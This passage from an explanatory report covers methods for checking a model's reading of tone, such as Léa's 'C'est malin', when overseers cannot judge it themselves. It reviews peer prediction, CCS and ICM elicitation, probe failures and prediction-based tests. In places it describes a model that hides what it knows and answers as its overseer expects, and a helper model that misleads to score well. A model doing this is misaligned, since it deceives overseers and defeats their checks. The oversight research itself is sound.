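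The fourth model can recover by giving a fuller answer, such as "The words are approving, but she is annoyed." The expert can then predict exactly how the literal models will answer, and all four models score 0.69. But recognising the irony still adds nothing to the fourth model's score, because no other model's answer depends on it. Similarly, a model would get no extra credit for being the only one that could tell whether Léa was being contemptuous or affectionate.

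Suppose we add a fifth model whose full answers also take account of irony. The expert can now use each of these two models' answers to predict the other's, and their average scores rise to 0.85, while the literal models stay at 0.69. So a correct reading doesn't need a majority, provided that at least one other rater shares it, the answers give enough detail and the expert can use that detail. A shared false reading can raise scores in the same way. If two models interpreted every exclamation mark as contempt, that would also help the expert predict their answers.

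Qiu and colleagues answer the objection about different background beliefs with a second theorem. If participants and experts come from the same varied population, and there are enough of them, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium. A lie that exploits one expert's beliefs is unlikely to work on the whole pool. The theorem requires the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

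(16*B*/ε) × log(*B*/ε + *A*/δ)

Here *A* is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that a participant could expect to gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. *B* combines how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's with how widely the background beliefs differ. A value of *B* = 1.4 allows each of these two components to change a probability by a factor of about two. With that value, two possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires nearly 900 participants and as many experts. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the experiments worked with small groups, but most teams probably couldn't meet the requirements for the guarantee.

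A large pool also doesn't correct a mistake that most of its population makes. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared models' emotion labels for texts in African American Vernacular English with labels from people inside and outside the community. For every emotion except love, the better models tended to agree more with the outsiders. Adding similar models to a pool would therefore enlarge the majority that labels the texts as outsiders do. A team assessing tone in such a dialect would probably gain more from recruiting two or three of its speakers, because each speaker could then get credit for recognizing a tone that the others also hear.

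## Drawing out what the model knows without labels

Agreement rates and peer prediction use only models' answers. If a model has learned to answer as its overseer would, its answers may leave out knowledge it uses to predict text. *Unsupervised elicitation* means drawing out what a model knows without giving it correct labels. One approach is to look for that knowledge in the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Another is to have the model label many texts and search for the set of labels that fits together best.

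### Finding a direction inside the model

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them through a series of layers before it predicts the next word. You can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If true statements tend to lie towards one side of this space and false ones towards the other, there is a direction that separates them. A *probe* is a small formula that estimates a property from the activations, here by measuring how far a point lies along such a direction.

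Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for such a direction without labels. For questions about tone, it would go like this:

1. Collect many passages, each with a yes-or-no question such as "Is Léa annoyed?"
2. Write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions.
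3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes merely from the last word.
4. Adjust a probe until its outputs for the two versions are consistent and confident.

The probe's output is *p* = σ(*θ* · *φ* + *b*), where *φ* is the list of activations, *θ* is the direction, *b* is an offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let *p*⁺ be the output for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ the output for the "No" version. They should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training therefore minimises the average of

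loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that gave 0.5 to both versions would be perfectly consistent, but the second term would add 0.25. The final answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example and counts as "yes".

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Exchanging *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the answer from 0.85 to 0.15. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the correct answers and kept the better one, which an overseer with no reference can't do. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle show which end is which. A joint statement is true only if both halves are, but a probe with true and false swapped will mark it "true" whenever it marks either half "true". This test wouldn't catch a model that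 swaps "ironic" and "sincere", because its mistaken judgements would still be logically consistent.

The experiments covered ten datasets, including two of positive and negative reviews of products and films. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. One would expect this if a model knows more than its answers show, but correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the extra text may have confused UnifiedQA instead of misleading it.

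### When the probe finds something else

Nothing in the CCS loss refers to truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it equally well. Take, for example, whether a passage mentions keys, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

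(*h* − *h*)² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

which is the lowest possible. What CCS finds therefore depends on which features are easiest to find in the activations, and truth needn't be among them.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also ran experiments to see whether training produces them. In one, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added, with perfect accuracy.

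In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again randomly chosen to be positive or negative about the review. The probes recovered Alice's opinion and not the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. But they expect the general problem to persist, because representing what different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and each person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth.

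Scenes with an emotional tone often include characters' opinions about how others feel. If Léa's brother tells a friend that Léa is furious, a probe meant to find her mood could return his opinion of it instead.

The results also raise doubts about how much the consistency requirement contributes. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most, doesn't use it. Yet when applied to the differences between "Yes" and "No" versions, PCA scored 70.1 per cent in the original experiments, only about a point below CCS. Most of the accuracy seems to come from comparing the two versions and finding the direction in which their differences vary most.

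### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's predictions instead of its activations. Suppose the model reads a list of remarks labelled "annoyed" or "pleased", with one label missing. If the labels follow a concept that the model has learned, it can predict the missing one with confidence. If they are random, it can't. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for the labels that best predict one another, using

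score = *α* × Σ log P(label *i* | text *i* and all the other labelled texts) − contradictions

where *α* sets how much predictability counts against contradictions. As an illustration, if the model gives each of three labels a probability of 90 per cent from the other two, the logarithms add up to −0.32. At 50 per cent each, they add up to −2.08.

The second term is needed because labelling every remark "annoyed" would also make the labels easy to predict. The rules can be very simple. For example, remark A can't sound angrier than remark B while B sounds angrier than A.

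A thousand yes-or-no labels have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, so no computer can try them all. ICM begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a text, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the others, and repairs any contradictions. ICM keeps the change if the score rises. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, which helps the search escape from early mistakes, but the probability of this is lower for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

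The table gives accuracy on new examples, in per cent:

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers to school mathematics problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |

The supplied labels were correct answers, except in the third task, where they were individual human annotators' choices. That task is probably the closest to tone, since it depends on how people react to a text. The last task is the closest to the overseer's situation, because five people who tried it were right only 60 per cent of the time, so human labels would have hidden the ability that ICM brought out.

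Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can improve without new information because the information is already in the pretrained model. They treat debate as a search for the set of answers that is jointly most probable according to that model, and ICM as a closely related method. For a setting with a few correct labels, they prove that the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy comes from starting with the model that most closely matches the process that generates the true answers. By this reasoning, ICM should work better for irony in French than in a dialect that is rare in the model's training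 data. It also follows that a misreading common in the training text could be part of a very coherent set of labels.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and models trained on ICM's labels did better. They suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in those labels fit it too. A model that mistakes playful insults for contempt will probably do so consistently, and training on its labels would reinforce the mistake.

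The method also can't find a concept that the model doesn't connect with the question. To show this, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Nobody could have guessed that rule, but overseers of tone may have private standards too. If by "angry" they mean "angry enough that her brother should apologise", they have to put that in the question.

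### The most prominent feature wins

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether unsupervised elicitation methods still work on less convenient data. Their methods included CCS, PCA, and bootstrapped prompting, a substitute for ICM that takes less compute and uses the model's labels from one round as examples in the next. They also tried easy-to-hard generalization by training a probe on simple comparisons of numbers. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

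In the first experiment, the model had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers chose one solution at random and added a distracting feature. In the *sycophancy* condition, named after models' tendency to agree with people, the prompt included the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer. Most methods did much worse in this condition than in the others:

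| Distracting feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's endorsement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Unusual punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The researchers think the professor's opinion is the feature that stands out most in how the model processes the text. They also tried a remedy proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately before looking for a direction. The remedy made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA in the sycophancy condition.

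Two further experiments used naturally occurring features. One dataset consists of political statements, each labelled for factual accuracy and for left or right leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the leaning labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions.

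The other dataset consists of comments from news sites. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The prompt stated the question clearly each time, so clearer instructions probably wouldn't have fixed this.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would help, because a large collection of directions might include the right one even if the most prominent direction is wrong. They combined either random directions or the leading PCA directions, and weighted each by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the easy number comparisons. They also trained probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. These combinations sometimes did better than the original methods, but none did reliably. The PCA ensembles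 that avoided the political distraction did not avoid the toxicity one.

A different problem arises when almost all the answers in a collection are the same. CCS and PCA did significantly worse on the mathematics problems when every solution in the training set was correct. Every "Yes" version was then true and every "No" version false, so subtracting each group's average should remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the last word. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but both methods then did as well as usual or better, which the researchers call surprising. People mean most of what they say, so an evaluator looking for irony will usually have a lopsided collection too, and can't easily predict how it will affect the results.

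### Confidence where there is no right answer

Ideally, a method would give confident answers only to questions that have an answer. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims, such as one about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and middling scores to the political claims. They used the larger Llama 3.1 70B for this experiment.

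They measured *relative confidence*, which is the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from variation among the mathematics scores. With *G* for the mathematics scores, *P* for the political ones, and μ for the average of each group,

relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

This measure is 50 per cent if the political and mathematics scores have the same average and spread. It approaches 100 per cent when the political scores all lie close to the mathematics average. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60 per cent, although some were good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. If the two sets of scores had the same average, a figure below 60 per cent would mean that the political scores had more than two thirds of the variance of the mathematics scores.

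*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary, describes two ways this happened. Some methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics, which is easy but useless. Others treated the political claims as ordinary factual ones, and bootstrapped prompting classified all the liberal answers as correct. The researchers concede that this mixture of topics is unrealistic. They also didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, as ICM does, and stronger models may behave differently. An overseer with no reference couldn't tell whether they do, because the answers these failures produce look just as confident as correct ones.

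### Anger, sadness and plain negativity

None of these experiments tested anger or irony, but it is reasonable to expect similar trouble with tone. Anger and sadness are both negative, and the difference between positive and negative is probably more prominent than the difference between anger and sadness. A method meant to detect anger might therefore detect negativity in general.

Suppose 100 remarks come from 50 happy speakers, 25 angry ones and 25 sad ones, and we use a probe that detects only negativity to answer the question "Is the speaker angry?"

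| Speakers | Correct answer | Probe's answer | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 happy | No | No | 50 |
| 25 angry | Yes | Yes | 25 |
| 25 sad | No | Yes | 0 |

The probe scores 75 per cent without distinguishing anger from sadness, and it would score the same on "Is the speaker sad?" An evaluator could detect this in a trial run with known answers by scoring the probe on the angry and sad remarks alone, where it gets only half right. The same check is needed for contempt and affectionate teasing, because the probe might detect only that both are remarks about a mistake.

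A text with an ambiguous tone may still get a confident label. If readers can fairly take Léa's text message as either annoyed or teasing, the most accurate output for a probe might be close to 0.5. But the second term of the CCS loss penalises such outputs, so a probe has a lower loss if it strongly favours either reading. ICM, at least with two labels, has to assign one of them to every text it labels.

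Canavan and colleagues avoided this in the comparison models they trained *with* labels, by giving the normative claims a target of 0.5 or the label "indeterminate". A team rehearsing in French could likewise include messages that readers had marked as open to both readings. It would then have to check whether the model's uncertainty carried over to new kinds of ambiguity.

### Sentiment inside the model

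Research on how models represent feeling suggests what a probe for tone might find. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, summarise earlier work that identified a single direction for positive and negative sentiment and showed that altering it changes a model's behaviour. Other studies they cite recovered sentiment from several layers of Llama models, or mapped emotions and the scales of valence and arousal (how calm or excited someone is).

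Du and colleagues asked what a single direction leaves out. They had GPT-4o write 3,536 short texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, each written in eight styles. Four styles varied in manner (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained), and four were adapted to particular readers, such as children or specialists. They ran the texts through versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven or eight billion parameters.

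For each event and style, they subtracted the activations for the negative text from those for the positive one:

Δ = *h*(positive) − *h*(negative)

Averaging these differences gave a shared sentiment direction, *B*, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each difference that lay along it:

remainder = Δ − (Δ · *B*)*B*

The average difference for new events pointed almost the same way as the shared direction, with a cosine between 0.953 and 0.975, where 1 means identical directions. But the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical individual difference. At 19 per cent, by Pythagoras's theorem, the remainder still has √(1 − 0.19), or 0.9, of the original length. The averages are similar because averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to each event.

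Some of the remainder depended on style. Using the remainder alone, the researchers could identify the manner of writing or the intended reader of new texts better than chance. They also steered Llama by adding a direction to its activations while it wrote. For example, when the prompt asked for a formal sentence and the researchers added the direction for "casual", the sentence usually became casual. GPT-4o rated the steered sentence closer to the target style than a control sentence in 92.8 per cent of 608 comparisons. Steering left the good or bad outcome unchanged in 150 of 152 sentences.

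So a probe that detects only whether a feeling is positive or negative will miss much of what distinguishes one expression of that feeling from another, even though some of this information is available in the activations. That availability is encouraging for reading tone from a model, but "formal" and "casual" are easier targets than contempt. The texts also don't separate the speaker's feelings from the event, because every negative text describes a bad outcome. The shared direction might track how things turned out instead of how the speaker feels. The dataset contains no texts in which a speaker responds positively to a bad outcome, such as Léa being amused after losing her keys.

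### Why a clear signal can still be wrong

Suppose a model takes every *C'est malin* for sincere praise. After the blunder, its activations lie towards the "pleased" end of the sentiment direction, and a good probe detects this easily. If someone then steers the model towards "annoyed", it writes an apology from Léa's brother instead of a boast. Both tests succeed even though the model's original reading is wrong. The probe shows how the model represents Léa, and the steering shows that this representation affects what it writes next, but neither test establishes how Léa actually felt.

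Training the probe on listeners' labels doesn't avoid this problem, because the probe then learns to predict listeners' impressions, which may differ from what the speaker felt.

A probe can be more useful for checking whether a model reports what it has computed. If the activations indicate that Léa is annoyed but the model answers that she is pleased, that would be evidence of the instrumental policy Christiano worried about. The evaluator would first have to check that the probe isn't detecting something else, such as the brother's mood or the misfortune of the keys. Scenes in which these differ from Léa's mood would help, and the team can check the answers for scenes in French.

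### Asking a second model to describe the activations

An overseer would prefer an explanation to the number a probe returns, so some researchers feed one model's activations into a second model, which answers questions about them in ordinary language. In Léa's case, the second model might answer that the first interpreted her remark as teasing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested whether such descriptions reveal anything that isn't already in the input text.

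They began with questions that earlier work had used to evaluate these methods, such as which currency a country uses. One method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the describing model to answer questions about activations. Another, Patchscopes, inserts the activations without that training. For comparison, the researchers gave the describing model the original text and no activations. The average shares of correct answers were:

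| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Overall, access to the activations gave no advantage. In a second experiment, a separate model reconstructed the input text from the activations. Answering from this imperfect copy worked about as well as LIT on most questions. A description could therefore be correct simply because the activations contain the text and the second model can read it.

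To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught only the first model facts about invented people with invented countries, foods and games. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question about these facts, even though the first model had learned them. They then taught the facts only to the describing model. LIT gave the invented answers 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question, although the model it was supposed to be describing had never learned them.

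The experiments used models with about eight billion parameters, and most of the questions were factual. Larger models or better training might give better results. But descriptions of tone seem especially open to this error, because almost any describing model will make its own judgement of whether *C'est malin* is a reproach. If it reports that the first model interpreted the phrase as annoyed, it may just be giving its own reading, and it probably shares many of the first model's mistakes.

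An evaluator can test whether descriptions of a model's activations reflect how it read a phrase. They train one copy of the model to read *C'est malin* as praise and another to read it as a reproach, then give both copies the same passage containing the phrase. If the descriptions are the same for both copies, they can't reflect how each copy read it.

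## Testing a tone judgement by what it predicts

An overseer who can't tell whether Léa is being contemptuous or affectionate can still use a dictionary to work out what her brother says next. If she is contemptuous, he will probably apologise or defend himself, and if she is teasing, he may joke back. A correct reading of her tone should therefore help someone who knows only the literal meaning of the conversation predict how it continues, and the overseer can check that prediction against the brother's reply.

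### Christiano's helper model

Christiano's tentative answer to the Klingon problem in 2020 used this idea. While the main model learns to predict Klingon text, a second model, the helper, learns to explain it:

1. Take a passage of Klingon and stop partway through.
2. Have the helper explain the phrases so far in English, with any background that seems useful.
3. Ask a person to predict the next Klingon word from these explanations.
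4. Adjust the helper so that people's predictions improve.

People would then use the trained helper to judge proposed translations, and their judgements would train a translator.

People can score the predictions without knowing Klingon, because the text contains the actual next word. The method also combines weak evidence from thousands of passages, which people can't do by debating one word.

One commenter asked what would stop the helper from cheating. Suppose the passage is a list of fruit and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could name the next word, or it could falsely say that the passage describes a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, which would lead to the same correct guess. With *C'est malin*, a helper could say that the brother is about to apologise, or claim that Léa is a judge and he is on trial. Either would help a reader predict an apology without explaining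 Léa's tone.

Christiano had already conceded that the scheme depends on the right *prior* over helpers, meaning how plausible each possible helper is judged to be before anyone sees how well it predicts. Without one, the helper could be another copy of the main model. He knew of no credible way to specify a prior over such complicated programs. In the discussion he was a little more hopeful about translation, where it might work passably to use a crude rule that the helper should mostly explain what terms mean.

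### A test with four replies

An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by using the idea only as a test and not allowing free explanations. The model reads the conversation only up to Léa's remark and picks one label from a fixed list, such as "admiring", "teasing", "contemptuous" or "neutral", so its answer can't spell out a reply.

Readers who know no French then see a literal translation of the conversation so far and of four possible replies, one of which is real. Some readers also see the label. Each reader divides 100 per cent among the four replies according to how likely each seems to be the real one. The false replies should come from similar scenes, because readers could rule out an unrelated remark, such as one about train times, without considering tone. Readers should also know who speaks next. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), in which a model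 wrote possible continuations, reports that the model made errors in tone and content because it lacked this information.

As an illustration, suppose that Léa was teasing and that the second reply is the real one:

| Possible reply, translated literally | No label | "Teasing" | "Contemptuous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am sorry, I will pay for the locksmith. | 25% | 10% | 45% |
| Stop laughing and bring the magnet. | 25% | 50% | 10% |
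| Thank you, I have been practising. | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| You should not have lent them to me. | 25% | 15% | 40% |

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the real reply:

gain = log₂(probability with the label / probability without it)

The label "teasing" raises the probability that readers give the real reply from 25 to 50 per cent, which gains log₂ 2, or 1 bit. "Contemptuous" lowers it to 10 per cent and loses 1.3 bits. A model whose labels had each effect half the time would average −0.16 bits. To break even, its labels would have to help on about 57 per cent of passages. Readers get the best score on average by stating the probabilities they believe. They should give every reply at least 1 per cent, since the score would be minus infinity if they gave the real reply zero. Peer prediction also uses a logarithmic score, but it scores forecasts of other raters' answers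 rather than of events.

Unlike the coherence checks, this test can catch a model that swaps two labels. If it calls teasing "contemptuous" and contempt "teasing", its labels will lead readers to choose the wrong replies, and its score will fall. This works only while readers take the labels in their ordinary sense. If they learned which reply was real after each question, they might notice that jokes tend to follow "contemptuous" and start taking the word to mean teasing. The evaluator should therefore withhold the correct answers until the end.

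The test also needs a control, because any label might change how readers answer, for instance by prompting them to think about feelings. The evaluator can shuffle the labels, so that each passage gets one the model chose for another passage. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing Test, used shuffled labels to find what values its measures would take if its linguistic features carried no information about the labels. It averaged over 10,000 shuffles in most cases. If different readers judge each passage with each of the four labels, the evaluator can calculate the result of any shuffle from their answers, without running the test again.

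If the model's own labels gain 0.3 bits on average and shuffled labels lose 0.2, matching each label to its passage adds 0.5 bits. A stricter version of the test shuffles labels only among blunders. In that version, labels from a model that can tell good news from bad, but not contempt from affection, would do no better than shuffled ones.

### How well tone forecasts later turns

Nobody seems to have run this test on tone labels for a language the readers don't know. The closest research tries to predict whether an online discussion will end in a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) paired Wikipedia discussions that began politely and ended in an attack with discussions from the same page that stayed civil. A simple model then predicted which of the two would end in an attack, using only the first comment and reply. It was right 55.4 per cent of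 the time when it used positive and negative words, and 60.5 per cent when it used signs of politeness or rudeness, such as greetings, hedges and blunt questions. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and people were right on 72 per cent of a sample of 100 pairs.

Predicting whether a discussion will end in an attack is still hard for larger models. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on nearly 20,000 Reddit discussions, half of which ended in an attack. The best model, Gemma2 9B, was right 71 per cent of the time. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, but the conversations themselves are probably somewhat unpredictable.

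A model that labels a comment "hostile" may be right even if the next reply is friendly, because a tense exchange can calm down. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) showed nine volunteers Reddit discussions one comment at a time and asked them to raise an alarm before any attack. After some practice, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2 9B, but they raised false alarms in 15.6 per cent of the civil discussions, compared with 36.2 per cent for the model. By the model's own estimate, tension fell immediately after 61 per cent of its alarms.

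Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024), in *How did we get here?*, came closest to testing whether a description of tone can replace the conversation. They wrote short summaries that described how people argued, including sarcasm, rudeness and changes of tone, but left out most of what they argued. Summaries written by one person alone consistently left out important information that the writer took for granted. The researchers therefore added a second person, who couldn't see the discussion and asked questions such as whether a comment was openly rude or just blunt.

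Twenty students guessed whether each discussion would turn toxic. Those who read the full text were right 60 per cent of the time and took 132 seconds per guess. With the human-written summaries, students were right 62 per cent of the time and took 31 seconds. The experiment covered only 20 discussions, so the two-point difference means little, but reading only the summaries did not measurably reduce accuracy.

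GPT-3.5's forecasts were right 58 per cent of the time when it was given ordinary summaries of what people argued, 60 per cent with the full text, and 67 per cent with machine-written summaries of how they argued. The summaries of how people argued also included tactics such as rhetorical questions, so tone may not account for all of the improvement.

These results suggest that real gains will be much smaller than the 1 bit in the illustration. A forecaster that is right 67 per cent of the time and always states 67 per cent confidence gains only 0.09 bits over a coin toss. An evaluator would need about 120 conversations for a 95 per cent interval around that gain to exclude zero. The next reply may be easier to predict than an attack several comments later, but a test with a few dozen passages would probably be too small.

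### Useful labels that may be wrong

*Social Orientation* (Morrill, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed list of labels much like the one in the proposed test. GPT-4 gave each of 30,021 Wikipedia comments one of eight labels from psychology, such as "Warm-Agreeable" or "Arrogant-Calculating". Adding these labels to the text helped a small model forecast attacks with 68.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best earlier result. A version of the method also helped with Chinese discussions.

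Yet GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 47 to 59 per cent of the time. Many mismatches were between neighbouring labels, such as "Cold" and "Arrogant-Calculating", so the labels were still partly informative. But an evaluator who saw only the improved forecasts could easily have concluded that the labels were accurate.

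*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) also reports a problem similar to the pineapple objection. It studies tests in which one language model uses explanations to predict how another system will classify texts. When the categories had meaningful names, the predictor often scored above 70 per cent without any explanation, apparently largely by classifying the texts itself. When the researchers replaced the names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, the highest-scoring explanations simply revealed which category each label stood for. The researchers recommend including an explanation of this kind as a baseline, to show how high an uninformative explanation can score.

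A tone label can also convey a model's forecast of the reply, even when the continuation is hidden. A model that predicts an apology might choose "contemptuous" because that label makes readers expect one. To check for this, the evaluator can change a fact that affects the reply but not Léa's tone, for example by adding earlier in the story that her brother never apologises to anyone. If the model then switches from "contemptuous" to "teasing", it is probably basing the label on his likely reply instead of her remark.

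Explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

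The logarithmic score penalises this. Suppose people with those accuracies always state 60 per cent confidence without explanations and 90 per cent with them. Their average score relative to a coin toss falls from +0.04 to −0.31 bits, although they are right slightly more often.

Language models acting as predictors gained much more from explanations than people did. The weaker of two models gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger about 15. An evaluator who replaced human readers with models to save money might therefore overestimate how much a tone label helps a person. The models might also infer the tone without using the label.

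### What happens between the users of a translation

An evaluator can also set up an exchange and see whether the two people understand each other, instead of predicting a reply that somebody has already written. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) did this for speech translation from English to Portuguese. A sender read out a request, such as a question for a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated it. A Portuguese speaker answered up to ten questions about the message using only the translation. A bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation, and the sender then rated how satisfied they were with it, how much they trusted it and how much they would rely on it.

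Across 1,738 exchanges, the senders' ratings correlated at 0.63 with the share of correct answers, 0.56 with the bilingual person's score, and between 0.42 and 0.49 with automatic metrics. The senders gave these ratings after seeing the marked answers and the bilingual person's score, so the first two correlations partly reflect that influence. Before seeing either, they had rated the same translations 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale, so people who couldn't read the translation tended to trust it too much.

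The questions concerned key facts such as names and quantities, so a cold translation of a warm message could get full marks. To cover tone, the evaluator could ask senders to record privately what they meant. If Léa's message was a tease, the person reading the translation would answer "Is she annoyed with you?", and Léa's account would determine whether the answer was right. No bilingual person would have to judge the tone. But the evaluator must be able to ask the sender, which isn't possible for most texts that an overseer comes across.

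### When the listener gets it wrong

A reply depends on more than the tone of the remark before it. Léa's brother may apologise because the locksmith is expensive, or joke because he jokes about everything. Contempt and affection can also lead to the same reply, and then the test can't separate them. Averaging over many passages reduces the noise from these other influences, but it doesn't help when listeners regularly misunderstand speakers.

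*Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) surveyed more than 16,000 Facebook users. Some said what they had meant by their own comment, and others said how they had understood a comment they replied to. Discussions were more likely to turn uncivil when the first commenter meant to share a fact, but less likely when the person replying thought the comment was sharing a fact. The researchers suspected that the incivility came from comments meant as facts but read as opinions.

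The study used a trained model to estimate how readers would perceive comments meant as facts. The more a comment looked like an opinion, the more uncivil the later discussion was. The correlation had the same direction in a smaller set of 330 comments labelled by people. These correlations don't prove that the misunderstanding caused the incivility, and the study is about facts and opinions rather than tone. But it is reasonable to expect replies to depend on the listener's impression of tone as well.

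The prediction test mainly measures whether a model can tell how listeners will take a remark. When Léa texts *C'est malin* as a joke and her brother thinks she is furious, he will probably send a long apology. A model that answers "angry" then scores higher than one that answers "teasing", even though Léa meant to tease.

To test what the speaker meant, the evaluator can have readers predict the speaker's next turn instead. After the apology, Léa might write that she was only joking, and a judgement of "teasing" would have helped readers expect that. But people don't always correct a misunderstanding, and Léa may not reply at all if she is still at work.
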